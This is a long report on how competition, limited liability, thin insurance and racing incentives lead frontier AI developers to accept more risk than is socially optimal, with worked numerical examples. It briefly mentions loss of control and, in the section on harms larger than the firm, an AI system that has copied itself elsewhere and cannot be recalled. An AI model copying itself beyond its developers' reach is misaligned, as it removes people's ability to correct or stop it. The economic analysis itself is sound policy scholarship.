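# Collective risk neglect by competing AI developers

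## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A few private companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computer chips, and each tries to release better systems before the others. Much of the harm these systems could do would fall on people who have no dealings with the company responsible. Economists, AI researchers and some people inside the companies have argued that this arrangement leads the companies to take more risk than is good for everyone. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies endorsed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. One obstacle, according to the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that a company may expect its competitors to keep going even if it holds back.

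A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the accord with an economic model. Chinese firms compete as well. China produced about 24 percent of the notable AI models of 2024 and the United States about 65 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

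The claim is that competing frontier developers accept risks they would refuse if they counted the costs and benefits to everyone, and that their incentives lead them to do so no matter who runs them. This report calls that behavior collective risk neglect. If the cause were reckless or greedy executives, the remedy would be simpler. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that rivalry can push two firms into excessive risk even when they know how dangerous the technology is, are patient, and have no taste for gambling. This theoretical result establishes that the outcome doesn't require bad character, but leaves open how closely real companies resemble the two in the model.

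Bengio and colleagues group the harms from AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as damage to labour markets or to people's ability to decide for themselves. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Many of these harms are collective, meaning that they spread over many people, most of whom do not own, work for or buy from the firm that caused them. Others are not collective. For example, a customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot can cancel the subscription, so the firm bears at least some of that harm itself.

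### What counts as neglect

To illustrate the definition, suppose a firm can release a new model three months early by skipping a round of testing. Skipping the tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. Of that, the firm would lose $50 billion (all it is worth), its rivals $150 billion between them, and everybody else $800 billion. Early release would bring the firm $400 million, though $300 million of this is business it takes from rivals. Users would gain $300 million from having the model sooner. The table shows each loss multiplied by its probability, in millions of dollars.

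| Whose gains and losses count | Gain from early release | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | 400 | 50 | +350 |
| All the competing firms together | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Everyone | 400 | 1,000 | −600 |

The firm releases the model. This is neglect because the firm would have refused if it had counted the risk to everyone. With small changes to the case, its decision would look the same from outside but would not be neglect.

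Suppose the firm honestly puts the chance of an accident at one in ten thousand. The expected loss to everyone is then 100 million dollars, well below the gain, so the firm would go ahead even if it counted the full loss. Its critics may think the estimate absurd, but their disagreement with the firm is about the probability of an accident. Matthew Barnett (2025), in a comment on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, argues that disagreements of this kind explain most of what looks like racing between AI companies. He reasons that human extinction would kill the engineers and investors along with everyone else, and that the main benefits of AI would also spread widely, so each company already weighs a large part of what society would weigh. If companies still choose different speeds, he argues, they have "a dispute over facts and forecasts".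 This objection is serious for extinction but much weaker for harms the company would survive, since a wave of fraud or a lost job in another industry costs a developer's shareholders little. Both explanations can also be true at once, since a company can underestimate a risk and count only a fraction of the loss it estimates.

A risk may also be worth taking. If users gained 1.2 billion dollars from the early release instead of 300 million, everyone together would be 300 million dollars better off, and a public-spirited firm would skip the tests too. Barnett draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones that compares faster growth in living standards with a one-time chance of extinction for a whole society. In the model, development continues until the extra growth is no longer worth the extra danger. So the fact that a company takes a grave risk, or even admits to taking one, does not establish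 neglect without an assessment of the benefits.

The firm may also be mistaken, estimating the risk at one in ten thousand because its tests missed a fault. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that overconfident companies may spend too little on reducing risk, and that a company may fall below a responsible standard without intending to. Removing the competition would not correct this kind of mistake, but better measurement might.

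In practice these explanations overlap. Competition that shortens testing will also produce more errors, and a firm that profits from a low risk estimate has little reason to look for a higher one. The clearest test is to hold the firm's beliefs fixed and ask whether its decision would change if it had to bear all the resulting harm. Nobody can run that experiment on a real company, so a single risky release is weak evidence for any one explanation over the others.

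### Some economics

External harm, which economists call a negative externality, is the part of a harm that the firm causing it does not pay for. For example, a householder who burns damp wood gets the warmth while the neighbours get most of the smoke. In the invented case, $950 billion of the $1 trillion in harm is external to the firm, including rivals' losses.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, whether or not they helped pay for it. Published safety research is somewhat similar. Each developer benefits from what the others publish, so it has less reason to pay for its own.

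In a commons problem, each user gains from using a shared resource but all bear the damage, so the resource is overused. For example, flatmates who share a hot-water tank take long showers until the water runs cold. AI developers might similarly use up shared resources such as public trust in the technology or society's margin of safety against an accident.

This can happen even when everyone understands the situation, because a bad outcome can be an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own. When everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better than if everyone had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

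We also need two standards to compare an equilibrium with. The joint optimum is the choice that would be best for the competing firms taken together. For example, two neighbouring cafés might both earn more if they closed at six, because staying open late mostly moves customers from one to the other. The social optimum is the choice that would be best for the firms and the people outside them combined, including residents who would like a coffee at eight.

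A firm can fall short of the joint optimum, the social optimum or both, and the remedies differ. The firm in the table misses both, so its rivals and the public would each prefer that it tested the model. If the accident would cost the rivals only 20 billion dollars, with the public bearing the rest of the trillion, the expected loss to all the firms together falls to 70 million. That is below their joint gain of 100 million, so the firms benefit from a practice that harms everyone else, as with much pollution. If the accident costs stay as in the table but users gain 1.2 billion, the firms would jointly prefer to slow down, but the public would be better off if they did not. Askell and colleagues give the familiar example of a price war: companies would rather avoid one, customers mostly gain, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing not to compete on price.

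Much of the economic theory about AI competition deals with the joint optimum, the outcome that maximises the developers' own combined payoff. Gan compares racing companies with companies that follow a common rule to reach this optimum, and notes that it leaves out benefits to consumers and losses to outsiders. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms could sustain restraint more easily if they took any account of the wider losses. An agreement that satisfies every developer could therefore still leave the public with too much risk or too little progress.

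### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A frontier developer bears only part of the harm that its systems may do.
2. The prospect of a catastrophe that would strike the developers too does not deter each of them enough.
3. Being first pays.
4. Nothing else offsets these pressures.

Therefore competing frontier developers accept risks that they would refuse on a full count.

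External harm alone is enough to cause some neglect of risk, even without competition. A monopolist that paid for only a twentieth of the damage it did would also take too many risks. Competition adds another reason to neglect risk, because a firm that stops to test loses customers to one that does not. Part of what a firm gains from haste is therefore taken from other firms. In the invented case, three quarters of the private gain is of this kind, and it cancels out when the gains and losses of all the firms are added together.

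The premise about shared catastrophe responds to Barnett's objection that if developers had as much to lose as society does, they would have enough reason to prevent the worst risks, and the argument would apply only to smaller ones. The usual reply is that one firm's haste increases the danger to every firm, but the firm counts only the damage to its own stake. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Whether it is large enough to matter depends on how much a firm would gain from haste, so the reply relies on the claim that being first benefits a firm.

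I expect most of the disagreement to be about the last premise. Because it is a negative claim, one can defend it only by going through the possible restraints (the law, customers, investors, directors, staff, conscience, agreements between firms) and showing that each is too weak. All four premises can also be partly true. A firm that paid for half the harm and had a conscientious board might still neglect risk, but to a lesser extent, and the sensible question would then be how much risk it neglects.

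### An early statement for AI companies

Askell and colleagues set out most of this in 2019 while working at OpenAI, which published a summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). They start from the observation that companies normally have good reasons to sell safe products. In the summary's example, people would not pay much for a car without working brakes. Injured people can also sue, and regulators can step in. In an ideal market, where companies and buyers both know the dangers, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in safety. Even the car market falls short of this ideal, because a brake failure can also injure pedestrians, who had no part in the purchase.

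Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI, for five reasons. First, buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI model, just as passengers cannot judge aviation software, so they cannot choose to pay more for a safer one. Waiting for failures to reveal the risks is dangerous because the first failure may be irreversible. Second, developers and regulators also lack information, because the inner workings of neural networks are hard to interpret. Third, much of the harm falls on third parties, such as defendants when a court buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending. Future generations cannot sue, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Fourth, it is difficult to write regulation for a technology that regulators do not understand well and that companies can move abroad. Fifth, if AI progress came in a sudden leap, one company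 could gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts could react.

The point about regulation is now somewhat out of date. In 2019, few laws were aimed at AI. By early 2026, a few jurisdictions had begun to require some risk-management practices, though Bengio and colleagues report that most remained voluntary.

Competition adds to these weaknesses. If one company cuts safety work to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. In the resulting race to the bottom, firms keep cutting until all are less safe than they would jointly choose. They end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues ask why this does not happen to drug companies, which also profit from speed. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market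 pressure already make drug companies pay for more of the harm from unsafe products.

They also write down when a firm will hold to a responsible standard. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival doing the same. Let a be its payoff if both are responsible, b if it alone is, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. The firm holds to the standard when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

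The trouble arises when the inequality fails for both firms although each prefers a to d. More trust raises p, and a law that fines careless firms lowers c and d. But each firm's payoffs include harm to outsiders only to the extent that it also hurts the firm. So even if the inequality holds and the firms adopt a standard they like, the public may still find it too low.

The 2019 argument is conceptual and heavily qualified, and it includes no measurements of how companies behave. Askell and colleagues say that being first may not be an advantage in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and enter a market that is better understood. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They assume that companies care only about profit because this gives a worst case, but they say they do not find the assumption plausible and warn that treating companies this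 way can be self-fulfilling.

### The market failure in the International AI Safety Report

Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues made a version of the argument in the closest thing the field has to an official review. They list market failures as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk, along with gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information, and institutions that adapt slowly. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI affect third parties. Their example is an AI system that lets people make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product.

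They write that a company which delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and that countries may likewise hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others will not. It is also unclear how existing liability law would treat such harms, partly because responsibility is divided among those who develop a model, build applications on it and use it.

Bengio and colleagues word the claim cautiously, writing that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between what companies have reason to do and what would be best for society. They don't estimate the size of the mismatch or recommend a particular policy. But they also report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence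 on how effective these are over the long term.

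## Harm to people outside the firm

When an AI system causes harm, its developer loses money too, as customers cancel, victims sue, insurers raise their prices and regulators impose fines. No developer bears the full cost of the harm, but the same is true of companies in other industries, such as car makers, so this premise alone settles little. It also matters how large the developer's share is and whether that share shrinks as the harm gets worse.

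### Customers and strangers

Suppose a company hands its bookkeeping to an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) and the agent deletes a year of invoices. The company knows what went wrong and whose product caused it. It may be able to recover some of the loss under its contract, and it can switch to a competitor the same week. The developer could also lose other customers who hear about the incident. The developer may lose less than the invoices were worth, but it loses something quickly, even if no judge or official acts.

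Suppose a fraudster uses an AI system to imitate a pensioner's grandson on the telephone. The pensioner has no subscription to cancel and will probably never find out which developer's system produced the voice. The developer's customer is the fraudster, and a safeguard that stops the fraud makes the product worse for him, so customer pressure discourages the safeguard. The outsiders harmed can also be companies. According to *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, the British engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with AI-generated likenesses of their colleagues.

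Studies of other industries find a similar difference between harm to customers and harm to strangers. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured how far firms' share prices fell when British authorities announced penalties against them. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they followed only misconduct that hurt customers or investors, not third parties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. Investors apparently didn't expect many customers to leave over pollution.

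Neither study covers AI companies, and a frontier developer may depend on public goodwill more than a stockbroker or a paper mill does. A spectacular accident might well drive away even customers it didn't harm. But for ordinary harms to people outside the firm, the studies suggest that most of the firm's resulting losses come through the legal system.

### Courts and the limit on what a firm can lose

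Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million. According to aicentral, the company alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers who read this cancelled contracts, costing it $25 million in sales in 2024. The summaries were written for Google's users, but the alleged harm fell on the company they described. Whether or not it wins, Wolf River can point to a false statement, name the firm that published it and count the cancelled contracts, which few outsiders harmed by AI could do. If AI made scams slightly more convincing and this cost a million people $100 each, the total would be nearly as large as Wolf River's claim, but no single victim would have a reason to hire a lawyer, and most couldn't prove which model the scammers used.

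American law protects AI developers less than it protected earlier internet companies. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. It may not protect a company whose own system helps write the text, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. The article also mentions lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged suicides and murders.

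A victim who sues for negligence generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that American courts can find a firm negligent even if it followed common practice in its industry. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat owner had breached a duty by failing to provide a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one too, but the court reasoned that a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that the tug lost without it. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards for AI safety could already carry legal weight, since a court could use them to decide what was reasonable. If so, a developer can't excuse skipping a test by showing that its rivals skipped it too. They add, however, that developers' secrecy about their testing makes it hard to establish liability.

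The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues report. But its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, covers software, so people can claim for injury or property damage from a defective AI product without proving negligence. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

Even if courts traced every harm to its source, liability may not make a firm careful enough if the firm cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages that a court awards against it. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything in both. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity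 company with assets of $100 million. It may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on making the plant safe, because it can lose only its $100 million.

The mathematics is short. Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *D* the harm. The best level of care for everyone minimises

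*x* + *p*(*x*)·*D*.

Suppose the law makes the firm pay for every accident it causes, a rule called strict liability, but the firm's assets *y* are smaller than *D*. If the firm cares only about its average gain or loss, it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*y*

instead. A reduction in the probability of an accident is then worth only *y*/*D* as much to the firm as to everyone. Shavell proves that care rises with the firm's assets, and that a firm with few enough assets takes none.

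The hypothetical firm in the previous section was worth $50 billion and risked an accident costing $1 trillion. Suppose it can spend $200 million on security that lowers the chance of such an accident from five in a thousand to four in a thousand. The security is worthwhile for the world, because it saves $1 billion on average. But it saves the firm only $50 million, so under strict liability the firm would not buy it.

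Negligence does better here. If a court would treat the security measure as reasonable care, a firm that skips it faces a five-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 billion, or $250 million on average. Buying the measure for $200 million is cheaper, because the firm then owes nothing even if an accident happens. Shavell shows that this holds generally. The judgment-proof problem weakens care less under negligence because taking care frees a firm from liability instead of only making liability less likely. But the careful firm then pays nothing for the remaining four-in-a-thousand risk, which costs everyone else $4 billion on average. A court that considers only whether the firm was careful also leaves out whether the project was worth doing. And the court must know what care was reasonable, which is harder for a new kind of AI system than for a radio on a tugboat.

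A company's shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, whether the losses come from damages, fines or departing customers. This limit hardly matters for a rich developer facing a $110 million claim, but it matters more for a smaller company, or one close to failure, which has less to lose from the same accident.

### Insurers and regulators

Insurance could in principle make a firm account for harm that exceeds what it could pay. If the $50 billion firm had to carry cover for the full $1 trillion, its premium would reflect the whole expected loss, and the firm would go ahead only with projects worth that premium. Firms have little reason to buy so much cover voluntarily. Shavell calculates that a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven tenths of the premium on damages he could not have paid himself.

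The law can make liability insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. But if the insurer cannot see how careful a firm is, it can't charge careful firms less, and an insured firm may take less care than one with its own assets at stake. Shavell imagines a power company worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance and so decides not to pay for more frequent inspections. A later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), adds that such requirements may also keep poorer firms out of activities they should be free to pursue.

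Frontier AI developers faced a more basic problem in 2026, because nobody sold enough cover. Insurers who specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Hindustan Times article. These insurers have a reason to make the exposure sound large, since they sell cover against it. Still, the cover available is far smaller. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.05% of $100 billion. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh also saw too little capacity, though he thought this was changing.

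Meanwhile insurers were preparing to withdraw some of the cover that businesses using AI already had. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most American commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes injury and property damage from cover for a business's products and completed work. All three apply to general liability insurance. National Law Review's *Client Alert* explains that companies ordinarily expect this insurance to pay when they injure an outsider.

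It is uncertain how far insurers will go. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Jergler in July 2026, had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but said nobody yet knew how many would do so. aicentral reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no plans to implement them. Another insurer, WR Berkley, proposed much broader wording that would bar claims linked to any actual or alleged use of AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through professional as well as general liability policies. Marsh told leading insurers that this would be a step backward and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

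Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that traditional policies still cover many AI losses, including accidents with autonomous vehicles and discrimination by hiring software. According to the Hindustan Times article, the broker Aon puts more than 90 percent of insured AI risk under "silent" cover, meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI by name. Silent cover may still pay, but *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report warning that it leaves claims open to dispute.

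An exclusion shifts the cost of an accident to the business that used the AI if it can pay, and to the victim if it can't. A business with its own money at risk may insist on a safer model or ask the developer to promise compensation, which returns part of the cost to the developer. A small business with no money is itself judgment-proof, so none of the cost returns to the developer.

Insurers worry most about many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whom aicentral cites, thought insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but could not price a fault in one widely used model that produced thousands of claims on the same day. Insurance normally works because customers' losses are largely independent, but a single fault can affect many companies that build on the same few models. So private insurance is weakest for the large shared accidents that a developer's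 own assets are also least able to cover.

Even a small insurance policy can do some good, because insurers often test an AI system before covering it, which amounts to an outside audit, and can demand safeguards as a condition of cover. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has said that when staff report a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny cover that protects executives from personal liability. That would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but it could also give them a reason to prefer that staff not put it in writing.

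Regulators can act before an accident happens and without identifying a victim. Shavell notes that a rule requiring safety measures before a firm may operate works even on a firm with few assets. How well the rule works depends on whether the regulator knows which measures to require, and a firm that complies still pays nothing for the risk that remains.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the developer. A developer that breaches them faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion whether the breach cost the public a million dollars or a trillion. Criminal penalties can go beyond the company's assets and punish the people who run it, but Shavell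 points out that they are expensive for society to impose. Proposals to tax risk in advance, or to make developers liable for one another's accidents, are also meant to get around the limit set by a company's assets.

### Benefits that the developer doesn't capture

A developer may pay for only a fraction of the harm it causes, but it also collects only a fraction of the benefit it creates. A student who pays $20 for a month of tutoring that she would have bought for $100 keeps $80 of the benefit, which economists call consumer surplus. Patients may benefit from a drug discovered with the help of AI without paying the developer anything.

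William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared the productivity gains of American businesses from 1948 to 2001 with the extra profits that innovation appeared to bring. He estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. This is an average across every kind of business over half a century, and a dominant AI company might keep far more. But even if the share for AI were ten times as high, most of the benefit would still go to others.

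Uncaptured benefits make a firm too cautious, and uncaptured harms make it too bold. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when the two cancel for a firm without competitors. In their model a new AI system is either safe or unsafe, and the firm knows only the probability that it is unsafe. A safe system brings the firm a profit and its users a consumer surplus. An unsafe one causes a catastrophic event, for which the firm pays part of the harm as liability. The firm's incentives match society's when

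external harm ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit.

Put more simply, the firm should pay the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit.

Suppose a safe system would earn the firm 10 and give users a consumer surplus of 40, while an unsafe one would do 500 of harm. The firm keeps a fifth of the benefit, so it should pay a fifth of the harm, which is 100. Let λ be the probability that the system is unsafe. If the firm can only release the system or abandon it, it releases when

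(1 − λ)·10 > λ·100,

that is, when λ is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. Society gains from the release when

(1 − λ)·50 > λ·500,

which gives the same 1/11. The table varies the liability and leaves everything else alone.

| Liability | External harm ÷ liability | Consumer surplus ÷ profit | Highest risk the firm accepts | Highest risk worth taking for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 4 | 33% | 9% |
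| 100 | 4 | 4 | 9% | 9% |
| 500 | 0 | 4 | 2% | 9% |

If the firm's assets cap its liability at 20, it accepts a risk of up to one in three. At a risk of 20 percent, the firm has an expected gain of 4, while everyone combined has an expected loss of 60. The firm neglects this risk even without a competitor. If it is liable for the full 500, it accepts a risk of only up to about 2 percent. It then refuses to release a system with a 5 percent risk, although everyone combined would have an expected gain of 22.5. A firm that paid for all the harm it did would therefore be more cautious than the public should want, unless a subsidy or something else also rewarded it for the benefits it gave others.

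Choi and colleagues also let the firm test the system for a period before release, and the same condition still makes the firm's choice match society's. Suppose that a test catches 80 percent of unsafe systems, that the periods before and after it count equally, and that the firm can withdraw a system once it proves unsafe. With liability of 100, both the firm and society would release at once if the risk were below 11 percent, test first if it were between 11 and 33 percent, and abandon the system above that. With liability of 20, the firm would not test unless the risk exceeded 38 percent, so at a risk of 25 percent it would skip a test that society would want.

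External harm doesn't by itself show neglect, because a developer may leave most of its harm with strangers and still take no more risk than a full count of costs and benefits would justify. The condition does add together the gains and losses of different people. The users who receive the 40 may not be the people who suffer the 500, and a person who loses her savings to fraud isn't compensated by someone else's cheap tutoring. This is a serious fairness problem, but the tutoring is still a benefit that must be counted when judging whether the developer neglects risk.

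### Harms larger than the firm

The balance in the example depends on liability rising with harm. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend raising liability as potential damage rises, but Shavell shows why this becomes impossible at some point. If the firm in the table is worth 100, liability and harm are in balance when the possible harm is 500. If the possible harm is 5,000, the highest risk worth taking for society falls to about 1 percent, and if it is 50,000, to about 0.1 percent. The firm still accepts a 9 percent risk because it has no more to lose than before.

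The size of accident at which this starts to matter depends on the share of the benefit that the firm keeps. At Nordhaus's 2.2 percent, a $50 billion firm that lost everything in an accident would bear its proper share of the harm if that harm were about $2.3 trillion. The firm would be too cautious about smaller accidents that still destroyed it and too bold about larger ones. On these figures, even the trillion-dollar accident would not make the firm reckless, which is a surprisingly favourable result for the developers.

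However, Nordhaus's figure concerns the whole value of an innovation, whereas developers usually choose between releasing a technology now and releasing it after further testing. The benefit of releasing now is then only what people gain from having the system a few months sooner, which may be small if a rival already offers something similar. In the original invented case, early release was worth as much to the firm as to everyone together, so the firm in effect received the whole net benefit of releasing early while bearing a twentieth of the harm. Uncaptured benefits are therefore a good argument for allowing AI companies to exist, but a much weaker argument against making them test for longer.

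The model also assumes that a firm can limit the damage from an unsafe system by withdrawing it, which is less plausible for catastrophes. Releasing a system early has some value in the model even when the system turns out to be unsafe, because the firm learns this and stops. Choi and colleagues note that this value disappears if the firm cannot withdraw the technology. A developer can take a chatbot that gives bad advice offline in an afternoon, but it cannot recall an engineered virus that someone made with the chatbot's help, and it may not be able to recall an AI system that has copied itself elsewhere.

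Governments have dealt with harms of this size before. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap makes prompt compensation more likely but does not limit the damage itself. Liability gives firms little further reason to prevent damage above the cap, so regulation has to make them take the additional care.

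Liability cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would kill everyone or destroy the institutions that enforce judgments, because no court would be left to award damages and no insurer to pay them. The developer's owners and staff would still lose everything they had, including their lives, and any deterrent would have to come from the prospect of that loss.

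## Catastrophes that would strike the developers too

The prospect of human extinction ought to deter almost anyone. A factory can send its waste downriver to other people, but extinction would also kill an AI company's owners and staff. Matthew Barnett bases his objection on this difference in his comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He adds that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out.

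His argument doesn't require developers to bear all the harm. They need only bear the same share of the harm as they receive of the benefit. Suppose that hurrying gives everyone alive a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe and a 3 percent chance of getting a life-saving cure that would otherwise come too late. An engineer who cared only about her own survival would hurry, and so would someone choosing on behalf of the whole population. If the danger were 5 percent, both would slow down. She is only one of eight billion people, but her risk and her benefit are the same as everyone else's, so her selfish choice matches the public one. (This leaves out people not yet born, whom she has no selfish reason to consider.)

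Fear of a shared catastrophe has influenced weapons developers before. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts how physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind. He later settled on a very low limit of about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls the precision of the calculated figure "pure fantasy", since the physicists might have had the wrong model.

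### What each firm counts

The engineer's choice matches the public's only when she gains nothing from hurrying that other people don't. Suppose three firms would each lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, and the winner of the race gets a $500 billion prize. If one firm speeds up, the chance of catastrophe rises by one percentage point, and the firm's chance of winning the prize rises by ten points while its rivals' combined chance falls by ten. The table shows the expected results for the firms in billions of dollars and leaves out everyone else.

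| Whose gains and losses count | Expected loss | Expected gain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that speeds up | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| All three firms together | 30 | 0 | −30 |

The firm speeds up, and so do the other two for the same reason. The chance of catastrophe then rises by three points while each firm's chance of winning returns to where it started, so each is $30 billion worse off. No firm gains by slowing down alone, because it would save $10 billion and lose $50 billion.

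These firms care about their own ruin, and each would refuse to speed up if that added more than five percentage points to the risk. But if all three accepted the full five points, they would add 15 points in total and gain nothing. Gan separates the effect of the shared hazard from the effect of competing for the prize. Here the competition matters more, because even a firm that counted its rivals' losses in full would give up $30 billion to gain $50 billion.

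If the catastrophe killed everyone, one percentage point of risk would mean about 80 million deaths on average. The $10 billion that the firm counts is $125 per death. The firm could also count the lives of its staff, but 5,000 employees valued at $10 million each would add only $500 million to its expected loss. The objection does hold for some people, since a founder who would refuse a 1 percent risk of dying, whatever the prize, would slow down.

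The researcher Carl Shulman replied similarly to Barnett. He wrote that a company with competitors considers only the risk it adds to the risk they already create, and that being slightly ahead or behind makes a large difference to the company. A developer whose models are months out of date may lose money on every sale while its competitors earn margins of 50 percent. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with the power that advanced AI might bring. Shulman says OpenAI was founded partly because Elon Musk worried about Google's leaders having that power.

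Barnett thought Musk unusual, and expected most senior executives to want ordinary profits rather than power over the world. He conceded that a small lead could make the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profits, and that companies might therefore take more risk than they would without competition. But he doubted that this effect made AI development much faster than would be best for society. He also pointed to export controls, tariffs and possible regulation as things that slow development.

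The size of the effect is still disputed. In the example, the firm would hold back if the prize were worth less than $100 billion, or if speeding up added less than two percentage points to its chance of winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because people may overestimate the prize and partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If speeding up would provoke two otherwise patient rivals to do the same, the firm should expect to lose $30 billion and gain nothing, but this gives it no reason to hold back when its rivals are already racing.

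Barnett argued that AI companies would be lobbying for everyone to slow down if they really preferred it, and in 2025 he knew of no such lobbying. The endorsements of pacing in September 2026 weaken his argument somewhat, though a company gives up much less by endorsing restraint than by practising it.

### Why dropping out does not help

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

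In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, even after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, a firm races even though it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

Suppose six firms are competing for a $500 billion prize, each with $1 trillion at stake, and AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. The firm that builds it first has a 60 percent chance of winning the prize and a 40 percent chance of losing its stake, for an expected loss of $100 billion. If a rival builds it first, the firm's expected loss is $400 billion. Each firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody will, it would rather be the winner. Wioletta Dziuda writes in an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that since a catastrophe would affect the firms anyway,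 "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

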